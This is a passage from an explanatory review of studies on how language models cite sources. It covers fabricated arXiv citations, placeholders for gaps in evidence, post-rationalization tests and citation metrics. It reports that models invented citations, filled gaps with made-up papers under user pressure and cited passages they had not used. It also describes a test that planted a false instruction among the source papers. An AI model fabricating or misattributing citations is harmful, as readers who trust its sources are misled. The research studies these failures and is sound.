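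GPT-4o-mini wrote 60 drafts and GPT-5.2 wrote 30. Software extracted every arXiv number and looked it up. It counted a citation as fabricated if the number did not exist or belonged to a paper with a different author or year.

| Model | Instructions | Fabricated citations | Gaps marked with a placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Any literature | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Paper Pilot rules | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
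| GPT-5.2 | Any literature | 34 of 135 (25.2%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Paper Pilot rules | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Without the rules, neither model marked any of the gaps in the evidence. GPT-4o-mini ignored the request for citations and covered all 60 gaps with confident prose that cited nothing. GPT-5.2 gave citations but fabricated 34 of them. Seven of those had numbers that don't exist, and 27 had real numbers with the wrong authors or years. One of the 27 credited a 2011 paper to "Kwiatkowska et al." with the number of an unrelated bioinformatics paper. GPT-5.2 also cited 41 real papers from memory. Jha and colleagues think the more capable model fabricated more because it followed the request more closely, which is plausible but hard to establish with two models.

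Under the rules, the models together fabricated none of 168 citations and marked 88 of 90 gaps. The fabrication result is less impressive because GPT-4o-mini produced 108 of the citations and had fabricated none without the rules either. GPT-5.2's 60 citations came from 15 drafts, so each draft cited the four supplied papers and nothing else. The gap result is much more striking, since the models had marked no gaps without the rules.

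Jha and colleagues did not test the restriction alone. Their second set of instructions both restricted the sources and permitted placeholders, so the experiment can't show which rule produced that change. A model that may cite only four papers and must cite something for every subtopic is in the same position as the model that has opened a marker and can't cite S7. It might well cite one of the four papers for a subtopic that the paper never mentions.

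The scoring would not have detected this, because it counted a citation to any of the four papers as sound, whatever the sentence said. "None of 168" therefore means that the cited papers existed and the citations gave the right authors and years. Nobody checked whether the papers supported the sentences that cited them, even for the four subtopics where evidence was available.

Two tests of legal citations better isolate the effect of letting a model abstain, because the models worked from memory with no list of allowed sources. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) reports that explicit permission to abstain made some models less likely to invent citations, but the share of correct citations stayed close to zero. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested four models on Taiwanese law. When allowed not to name an exact article, three of them named one in only about 5% of their answers, but 85.7%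 of those answers still appealed to the law in general terms, with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". A placeholder in a fixed format is better than such phrases because a program can search for it and a person can see what is missing.

Placeholders worked less well for numbers. In a preliminary test with made-up data, Jha and colleagues asked models for results missing from the data, such as a program's running time. Even under the rules, GPT-4o-mini invented figures for 16 of 60 missing results, while GPT-5.2 invented none.

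A user who won't accept gaps can also undo the effect of permitting them. In another test, the models wrote drafts under the rules, and the user then said that the editor would not accept placeholders and asked for a real citation in place of each one. GPT-4o-mini filled 26 of 36 gaps (72%) with papers that were either outside the supplied set or made up. GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24 (8%) and otherwise tended to ask the user for a paper on each missing subtopic. Jha and colleagues also hid a note among the supplied papers that falsely said the restriction no longer applied. Neither model acted on it for any of the 60 gaps, so pressure from the user was much more effective than an instruction planted in the sources.

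Insistence doesn't always have this effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence did not settle a claim, models abstained more often if the user pressed them to confirm it, by 41.3 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. But a demand for a citation asks the model to produce something, whereas a model asked to confirm a claim can say that it can't, which the study counted as abstention. The same study found that Gemma abstained less often, by 31.9 points, when the conversation already contained a confident statement from the assistant. This is discouraging for formats in which the model writes the claim first and looks for a source afterwards.

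A mask would have stopped all 26 of GPT-4o-mini's breaches, since Jha and colleagues counted a breach only when the model cited something outside the four supplied papers. But the user's pressure would have remained, and the model could still have replaced each placeholder with a citation to one of those papers, which would not have counted as a breach.

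## How models choose which retrieved passage to cite

A model doesn't always cite the right passage, even when the search has retrieved it. Suppose the user asks how much the blood-pressure drug lowers systolic pressure, and S1 gives the answer, 4 mmHg. The model may read the figure in S1 and cite that passage. But if the model saw reports of the trial during training, it may instead write the figure from memory and then cite whichever passage looks close, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*.

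The term is about provenance, not support. A citation can fail on either one alone:

| Where the model got the claim | The cited passage supports it | The cited passage doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| From the passage | The model reads "4 mmHg" in S1 and cites S1 | The model reads S1, concludes that the drug prevents strokes, and cites S1 |
| From memory | The model remembers "4 mmHg" and cites S1, which agrees | The model remembers "4 mmHg" and cites S3, which is about the same trial |

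Wallat and colleagues also illustrate the last case with an example about the capital of Germany. The model may cite a document because it contains the word "Berlin", even though the document says only that Berlin has the best nightlife.

Since the finished answer doesn't show which row applies, researchers have altered the passages to see how the model's answers and citations change.

### The planting test

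Wallat and colleagues ran the first such test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. In this four-step test, the model received real users' questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia.

1. The model answers the question and cites passages.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and paste it onto the end of a different passage.
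3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in the retrieval set.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The bare words "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage often attracted a citation, even though they are no evidence about which penguin is the biggest. When researchers pasted the phrase into a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else. In about a third of the reruns, the new answer did not contain the phrase.

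Cohere's prompt may encourage this behaviour. It tells the model to write the answer once without citations and then again with them, so the model writes its claims before it adds any citations.

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control. They subtract one rate from the other:

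attributable rate = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The four-word sequence with the most letters in each sentence was then inserted into a passage that the sentence did not cite.

One question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still among the retrieved passages.

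In the main version of the test, which uses passages the model retrieved but did not cite, the control rate has to be zero. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, which produces the original answer again because the software always picks the most likely token. That answer did not cite the passage for that sentence.

The control matters much more for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because they had a citation, so if any citation to the passage counts, the citation rate without the planted words is 100%. With the planted words it is 79% to 90%, which would look like a very high rate of post-rationalization if there were no control. When they counted only citations on the matching sentence, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage,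 so how much of it would remain after a control depends on how strictly they matched citations to phrases.

The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words in the main version of the test. The first column of results is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the rest are for three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
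|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate for the first three sets, which use Wikipedia, at roughly one citation in seven. Their counts for the original model add up to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth uses ordinary web pages and has longer answers, and the study doesn't show which of these differences lowers the rate.

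The three agents were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on which passage the model cited, so the training did not encourage more careful citation, and none of the agents showed an improvement. The only clear difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3.0 points lower than the original model. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it may have missed a small improvement. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might cite differently when they run their own searches.

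The researchers suggest using the planting test during training. The software would plant a few of the model's own words in an uncited passage and penalise the model if it switched its citation to that passage. This takes little compute because it doesn't need another model as a judge, but a model might learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage.

The planting test shows that a few matching words can move a citation, but not that the model answered from memory. In the Joker example, the model may have read the name in the Ledger passage both times and put the marker in the wrong place only the second time. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the changed citation may be reasonable, because the planted words really are in the cartoon passage and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

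### The substitution test

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether answers came from memory. Their method builds on *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), which replaced the answer in a passage with a different one to see which a model would give. A model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time.

Abbas and colleagues let the model answer a question from five retrieved passages, then look for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question. They replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. If the model now gives the false number, it used the passages. If it repeats the original number, which is no longer in its input, it must have relied on memory. They discard most answers that contain neither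 number or both as undecided.

For a question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the altered passages dated the film to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1977, from memory, but cited three of those passages. When it was asked when the first iPhone came out and given passages that said 1967, it answered June 29, 1967, which is obviously wrong but did come from the passages.

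The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The number before the "B" in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of memory claims with a citation | Share of passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
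| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from a passage or from memory. Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they store more facts, but the Llama model did so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size.

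Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 claims it made from memory, even though the passages gave a different number. None of those claims had the asserted number in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims it took from the passages. The figure was zero because the researchers had removed the number from every passage, so it doesn't show that all such citations lack support in ordinary use, where the passage would usually still contain the right number.

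### Why a check of support doesn't reveal provenance

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an entailment model, a common automatic test of support, could identify which claims came from memory and which came from the passages. They paired one claim of each kind and measured how often the entailment model gave the claim from memory the lower score, which would happen half the time by guessing. With Qwen2.5-7B's claims and the passages it had cited, the rate was 53%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Three other entailment models did no better overall.

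The researchers argue convincingly that, in ordinary use, a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes a check of support. If S1 reports 4 mmHg and the answer gives the same figure, even a perfect check would approve the citation, whether the model took the figure from S1 or from memory.

But the argument doesn't fit the test. The date was 1977 in the answer and 1952 in the passage, so a perfect check would have rejected the citation. The entailment model even gave claims from memory a higher average score (0.33) than claims from the passages (0.21). The experiment therefore shows that these entailment models can miss a wrong date, which is a separate weakness.

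A more promising approach compares how likely the model is to write the disputed number with and without the passages. If removing the passages makes little difference, the number probably came from the model's memory. This approach ranked pairs correctly 79% of the time, averaged over the six models. But at best, 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory.

The main difficulty is that the method detects what a model knows, which is only loosely related to what it used. A model can know a fact and still take it from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of those it followed the altered passages.

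### How the size of the change affects the result

The share of claims from memory depends heavily on how far the false number is from the true one. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with three sizes of change to the year:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

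When an altered passage dates a 1977 film to the nineteenth century, a model is right to reject the date, but the test still counts its answer as coming from memory. The smallest change is therefore the fairest measure, because a model has little reason to distrust a date that is only a few years off. Even then, the test measures how strongly a model favors its memory over a passage that contradicts it. It can't show what the model does when the two agree, which is usually the case.

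In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found the same pattern in six models, including commercial ones. They asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. It answered 20 mg without a passage and 30 mg with the correct passage. When the passage gave 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the passage gave 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Models were also more likely to follow a passage when they had been less confident in their answer without it.

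The rates also depend on other details of the test, so neither 1.2% nor 15.7% is a fixed property of a model. Abbas and colleagues first replaced the number only in the body of each passage, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". As a result, they wrongly counted many answers as coming from memory. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate rose from 5.4% with no sample answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

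The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often flagged the alteration. When the passages dated the last season of the reality show *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date with citations but added that it might be an error. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave both the passages' number and the one from its memory, and disputed the source. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than either number alone. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they assert the false number, but excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

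### Matching names inside the model

van Dort and Heuss looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and ran the model twice on each. In one run the prompt included a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other it included an unrelated sentence of similar structure. The model tended to cite the first document and not the second.

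They used *activation patching* to find out which parts of the model make this difference. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text. Activation patching copies some of these activations from one run into a second run and changes nothing else. If the second run then behaves more like the first, the copied activations carry information that matters for the behaviour.

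The behaviour here is the model's preference for starting a citation (the bracket's score minus the full stop's). The effect of a patch on the run with the unrelated document is:

effect = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one set of activations raises the −2 to 1, the effect is 3 / 6, so the patch restored half of the difference. The researchers also copied activations in the opposite direction to find which parts of the model are necessary for citing.

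The process starts when an early layer enriches the activations for "Uganda" in the document. The model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same words in both runs, but swapping the activations for that name alone was enough to restore or break the preference for citing. These activations seem to mark the name as one that also occurs in the document.

Many parts of the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. But no single head could restore much of the tendency, so citing seems to require several conditions at once.

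The activations for the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important, as they should have been if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite may run in parallel with writing the answer and rest largely on shallow matching of names. This would explain why planting "Heath Ledger" in a cartoon summary attracts a citation, although that experiment used a different model. It would also mean that a model could plausibly cite S3 for almost any claim about the trial S3 describes.

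The evidence that these parts control citing is strong, because van Dort and Heuss could change whether the model cited by adjusting them. Amplifying them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones. But each prompt in the main experiment had only one document, so the results are better evidence about whether the model cites than about which passage it picks. When the researchers amplified the same parts on questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. They also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't rule out that answering and citing share some steps.

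Memory can also help a model cite correctly. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied two small Llama models that wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. They measured activity in the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store much of what a model knows, as the models wrote each source number. Activity was higher when the cited document supported the claim than when it did not. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model using its memory to confirm what it has read. The finding is a correlation with other possible explanations, but it is a reason not to treat every use of memory as a fault.

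### Choosing between two good passages

A model can't use matching names to choose between two passages when both name the right thing and support the claim. *CITECHOICE* examined this situation with a GPT-5.4 search agent and everyday questions. The study selected 113 pairs of web pages in which both pages came from the same search and contained evidence for the same fact, so the agent could properly cite either.

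Across all its searches, the agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those in fifth place. Most of this difference seems to come from the pages themselves, since search engines put better pages first. To measure the effect of position alone, the researchers swapped the two pages in each pair, kept the rest of the conversation fixed, and had the model write the answer again. Moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and a second test on separate data found no effect.

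Layout also affected the citations. The researchers made two versions of one page in each pair. Both versions had the same facts, but one used plain paragraphs and the other used headings and lists or a table. The structured version received an average of half a citation more per answer, although the answers did not contain more citations overall. In one pair, both pages explained that some countries require a passport to be valid for six more months. The agent cited one of the pages only when it had the structured layout.

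Which page a model cites depends partly on chance. When the model generated answers again from the same input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. If it cites only one of two equally good pages, that page didn't necessarily influence the answer more than the other.

### How far these results apply

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and current commercial models are far more capable. They may use passages more accurately, but they also retain more facts from training, and within the Qwen family the larger models relied on such facts more often when answering. *FutureBench* (2026) suggests that what newer models learned in training still affects whether they follow a passage. When passages contained a false answer, GPT-5.1 adopted it in 92.0% of cases about events after its training data ended, but in 42.7% of cases about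 earlier events, which its training data could cover. That study did not examine citations. The planting and substitution tests need only a model's answers, so researchers could also run them on commercial products.

The questions are also mostly short and factual. The substitution test only works on answers that contain a number to replace. About 70% of answers in the main question set had one, but only 16.5% of the longer explanations in another set did. Abbas and colleagues can't say whether claims without numbers behave the same way.

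A study of legal reasoning offers a partial comparison, with harder tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open models to name the legal authority behind each decision, and the models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers. In one task, a model had to choose which of five legal rules an earlier case stood for. When the researchers replaced the name of that case with "Doe v. Roe", the models changed their choice at most 21.7% of the time. The name had little influence, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because the unchanged text may have been enough to identify the right rule.

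The edits are unnatural, since real plot summaries don't end in four unrelated words about an actor and real encyclopedias rarely agree on a false date. The tests show that a model can cite a passage that wasn't the source of its answer, but their percentages don't apply to ordinary documents.

### Whether provenance matters if the passage supports the claim

Someone checking a single fact has very little need to know which source the model's answer came from. If S1 is reliable and reports that the drug lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg, it is equally good evidence whether or not the model read it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from sources that influenced it. They argue that question answering and fact checking need only the first kind, while finding the cause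 of a model's errors and drafting legal documents need both. Their paper is mainly about influence from training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages.

Abbas and colleagues take the stricter view that a passage cannot confirm a claim unless the claim came from it. This seems wrong for an individual passage. People often remember a fact and then look it up, and the reference work confirms it just as well as if they had read it there first.

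A model that starts from a fixed answer is more likely to cite the retrieved passages selectively. Suppose the retrieval set contains two equally good trials of a drug, one in which it lowered blood pressure by 4 mmHg and one in which it had no effect. A model that remembers the first result and looks for a passage that agrees will cite the first trial and ignore the second. The cited passage fully supports the claim, but the reader gets a misleading picture of the evidence. A model that reads both trials before answering can also leave one out.

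Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are difficult and many readers can't judge whether a passage supports a claim. Such readers may trust a claim because they take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document, even if it actually worked from memory. This is a real problem, but a reliable check that the passage supports the claim would help these readers more than knowing whether the model used the passage.

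Provenance matters most to whoever runs the system. Suppose a hospital lowers the maximum dose in its guidelines from 30 mg to 20 mg. A model that takes the dose from the guidelines will give the new figure, but one that answers from memory may keep writing 30 mg and citing the page that now lists 20 mg. Before the change, that model's answer was correct and the page supported it, so checking whether the cited page supports the answer could catch the error only once it appeared. Only a test of provenance could have warned the hospital beforehand. The hospital could run this test by changing a few doses in a private copy of the guidelines and seeing whether the model's answers change too.

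## How often existing sources fail to support the claims citing them

Published estimates of how often an existing source fails to support the claim citing it range from about 5% to 60%. Much of this spread comes from what each study counts as a failure. A source may contradict the claim, not address it, or support only part of it. Most of the studies also let the model generate references freely and then checked the ones that existed, so their rates may not apply to a system that restricts which source identifiers the model can cite.

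### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers still score support with two measures from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). Gao, Yen and colleagues gave models a question and a few numbered passages of 100 words each. They instructed the models to cite the passages by number but did not use a mask to enforce this. Each sentence of an answer counts as one statement, and an entailment model judges whether the cited passages support it.

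Let C be the set of passages cited for a statement s. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the entailment model finds that the text P entails s, and 0 if it doesn't. *Citation recall* measures whether the cited passages fully support the statement:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

The entailment model reads all the passages in C joined together, so two passages can each supply part of the evidence. *Citation precision* looks for citations that add nothing. A citation c is *irrelevant* if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can support it without c:

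φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

An answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Here are both for a three-sentence answer about the blood-pressure drug, using the passages S1 (the 4 mmHg reduction), S2 (no measurement of strokes) and S3 (312 adults over 60).

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Precision |
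|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered average systolic blood pressure by 4 mmHg. | S1, S3 | 1 | S1: 1, S3: 0 |
| The trial enrolled 312 adults over 60 but did not measure strokes. | S2, S3 | 1 | S2: 1, S3: 1 |
| The drug prevents strokes. | S1 | 0 | S1: 0 |

In the first row, S3 is irrelevant because S1 supports the sentence without it. In the second row, neither passage is enough alone, so both count as relevant. Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. A second passage that also reported the 4 mmHg reduction would not lower precision. Gao and colleagues allow redundant sources because human writers often cite them to make a claim more credible.

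All five citations in the table are valid. An answer with only valid citations can even score zero on both measures: "The drug prevents strokes [S1]. It works best in people over 60 [S3]. The trial recorded fewer strokes than expected [S2]." None of the cited passages supports the sentence that cites it.

Recall treats an uncited sentence and a badly cited one alike, so a recall of 50% may mean that half the sentences have no citation or that half have a bad one. Precision helps to tell these cases apart because it only averages over citations that are present. But if a sentence makes two claims and its source supports one of them, both the sentence and the citation score zero. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a later measure, ALiiCE, that splits sentences into single claims and scores each one.

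An answer can also score well on these measures without being good. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get nearly perfect citation scores by copying out the top search result and citing it.

In the original tests, ChatGPT had 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, the figures were 51.1% and 50.0%. Those models are long obsolete, but newer models did not automatically score higher. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports 61.4% and 58.1% on ALCE for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024.

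### FullCite

Unlike tests that let a model cite anything, the experiment by Yeginbergen and colleagues can show which failures remain after citations are restricted, because one of its settings limited both identifiers and quotations to the supplied documents. The researchers also examined what the model cited, whereas the Paper Pilot test counted any citation to a supplied paper as sound.

The FullCite framework requires a document identifier and an exact quotation after every claim. Its tests used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The questions were 580 general-knowledge questions from ASQA, 678 biomedical ones from BioASQ, and 1,519 from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields.

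The paper compares three methods. The first simply prompts the model to use the format, and the second enforces it with constrained decoding. The third, which the paper calls "posthoc", differs from the usual after-the-fact citation because the model still writes its citations along with the answer. Software then replaces any slightly misquoted passage with the most similar passage in the document the model named, provided their similarity is at least 0.7. Similarity is the number of words the two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. In one case, a model wrote "culturally responsive" where the source has "culturally responsible". Constrained decoding would have stopped at that word and restarted the answer, while the third method found the right sentence and corrected the quotation.

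Each cell below contains two scores out of 100. The first is the document score, for citing the right documents. The second is the passage score, which compares the quotations with reference passages.

| Model and method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompting | 33.87 / 12.80 | 58.08 / 6.18 | 56.42 / 5.56 |
| Qwen3-8B, constrained | 74.59 / 55.11 | 43.37 / 17.35 | 65.80 / 27.23 |
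| Qwen3-8B, aligned afterwards | 80.98 / 61.87 | 49.25 / 24.23 | 53.92 / 28.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompting | 18.16 / 12.42 | 36.57 / 28.84 | 42.15 / 16.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B, constrained | 39.43 / 29.99 | 38.91 / 20.76 | 56.06 / 27.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B, aligned afterwards | 53.17 / 41.80 | 43.37 / 20.90 | 44.18 / 30.13 |

The passage score is lower than the document score in every cell. With constrained decoding, the gap for Qwen3-8B was 19 points on ASQA and 26 on BioASQ. The constraint rules out invented documents and altered quotations, so the low passage scores result from which text the model chose. The document scores on ASQA are also less impressive than they look, because those questions came with only 1.6 documents on average and the model had little opportunity to choose the wrong one.

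After its last retry failed, the program left 41.7% of ASQA questions unanswered with alignment and 56.6% with constrained decoding, but no more than 5% of BioASQ questions. These questions probably don't lower the scores in the table, because if each scored zero, the average ASQA document score under constrained decoding could not exceed 43.4, and the two models average 57.0. The stricter methods therefore look better partly because they dropped the harder questions.

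The models also cited documents near the top of the input far more often than later ones. BioASQ always supplies five documents, and with prompting alone 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, compared with 40% if they had been spread evenly. Constrained decoding did not help; the share was 83.9%. Most answers cited only a few of the relevant documents, so a low document score can mean that an answer left out relevant documents as well as that it cited poor ones.

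A quotation that misses the reference passage may still support the claim. Suppose the reference passage for the 4 mmHg claim is S1, but the model quotes another sentence from the same paper, "Average systolic pressure fell from 152 to 148 mmHg." That quotation fully supports the claim but gets a low passage score. Conversely, a model that quotes S1 but concludes that the drug prevents strokes gets a perfect passage score for an unsupported claim. A passage score of 17.35 therefore doesn't mean that 83% of the citations lacked support.

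Yeginbergen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 1 to 5 how well each quotation supported its claim. All three methods received high average ratings, with alignment slightly ahead. This is good evidence that many quotations that missed the reference passage were still adequate. But they warn that the model wrote each claim and its citation together, which probably makes the two more similar whether or not the source supports the claim. This matters most for plain prompting, where the model can invent a quotation to fit the claim it has just written. With constrained decoding, the quoted words must come from the document, but a quotation taken out of context can still mislead a judge who sees little else.

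The test was easier than many real searches in one respect, because the researchers removed about 350 ASQA examples and 500 ExpertQA examples with retrieved documents that gave background on the right topic but didn't answer the question. A model in ordinary use would have to recognise such documents and decline to cite them.

### Real papers cited for the wrong claims

OpenBioRQ, Jeong's biomedical test, didn't restrict identifiers, so the models wrote the ID numbers of papers and trials themselves. Jeong had an AI judge, GLM-5.1, compare 4,649 citations of existing sources with the claims they accompanied, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, repeated the comparison. In the table, "wrong paper" means the paper exists but doesn't support the claim.

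| Model | Real citations | Supporting | Partly supporting | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4, which wrote nearly three quarters of the citations. GLM-5.1 did far worse than the others, even when it judged its own citations, but it wrote only 97.

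The headline failure rate of 15.9% leaves out the largest group, the nearly half of citations that supported their claims only in part. Whether these count as failures affects the rate more than the choice of judge does. Jeong had a judge recheck 25 of these citations under a stricter rule, which rejected papers that were tangential, studied the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction. Ten of the 25 failed. Jeong estimates that the true failure rate could be as high as 25%, though the sample is small.

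Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed evidence in the body of a paper. But when a judge read the full text for 149 citations, it put 16.1% in the "wrong paper" group, about the same share as before. In a small sample, a person without medical training found fewer errors than either judge. The rates are estimates until experts check them.

A restriction on identifiers would probably have prevented some of these errors. For example, a mask would have blocked the eye study cited for a vaccine's efficacy, unless the search had also returned that study. Jeong doesn't report how many of the wrong papers were in the search results, so the study can't show how many errors a restriction would leave. A wrong citation was also weak evidence about the rest of an answer. Among answers that met Jeong's requirement for real evidence but also cited a wrong paper, 73% cited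 a supporting paper as well.

Jeong also checked reference answers that a language model had written for the same benchmark. Nearly all the PubMed IDs in them were real, but about 74% of the cited papers did not support the claims citing them. Jeong had used these answers only as background when writing the grading criteria. A researcher who treated their citations as correct when grading models would have penalised the models for disagreeing with faulty citations.

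### Research agents

The web study by Onweller and colleagues also let models cite any web address. It tested 14 models as research agents and checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% of the facts were supported. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 98.7% of links working, 95.7% leading to relevant pages, and 76.8% of facts supported. GPT-5 Mini wrote the most citations, and 38.9% of its facts were supported.

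When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls an agent could make from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates of working links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models confuse facts when combining many pages. A longer search may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

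Two of the study's rules lower the support figures. A page that left the judge uncertain counted as a failure. The software also assigned a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding sentence that had none, although the writer may have meant it only for the last one. Rao and colleagues cite much higher figures from another benchmark, FACT, where sources supported 78% of the citations from OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% of those from Claude with search. The gap is too large to treat either set of figures as the normal rate for research agents.

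Support also depends on how much of each source the model sees. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model on a fixed collection of research papers. Showing it more text from each paper improved support, but even in the best case, about 42% of its cited claims were unsupported. This differs from the approach of Onweller and colleagues, whose agents gathered more sources. The small-model test used one model and one random seed, so it is only weak evidence that reading more of each source would help a larger agent.

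In legal reports, a model can also describe a law correctly but apply it to a case the law doesn't cover. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 72 research tasks in Chinese law and scored each citation on whether the source existed, whether it was described faithfully, and whether it supported the point at hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for existence, 0.92 to 0.96 for description, and 0.89 to 0.92 for support. For several systems, existence was as much of a problem as support.

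Li and colleagues then gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, additional tools for searching laws and cases. The total number of court cases cited in its reports rose from four to 146. The score for existence barely changed (0.90 before and 0.91 after), but the score for support fell from 0.91 to 0.88. This decline is small, yet because the reports cite far more cases, they may contain more misapplied ones than before, even though nearly all of their sources are real.

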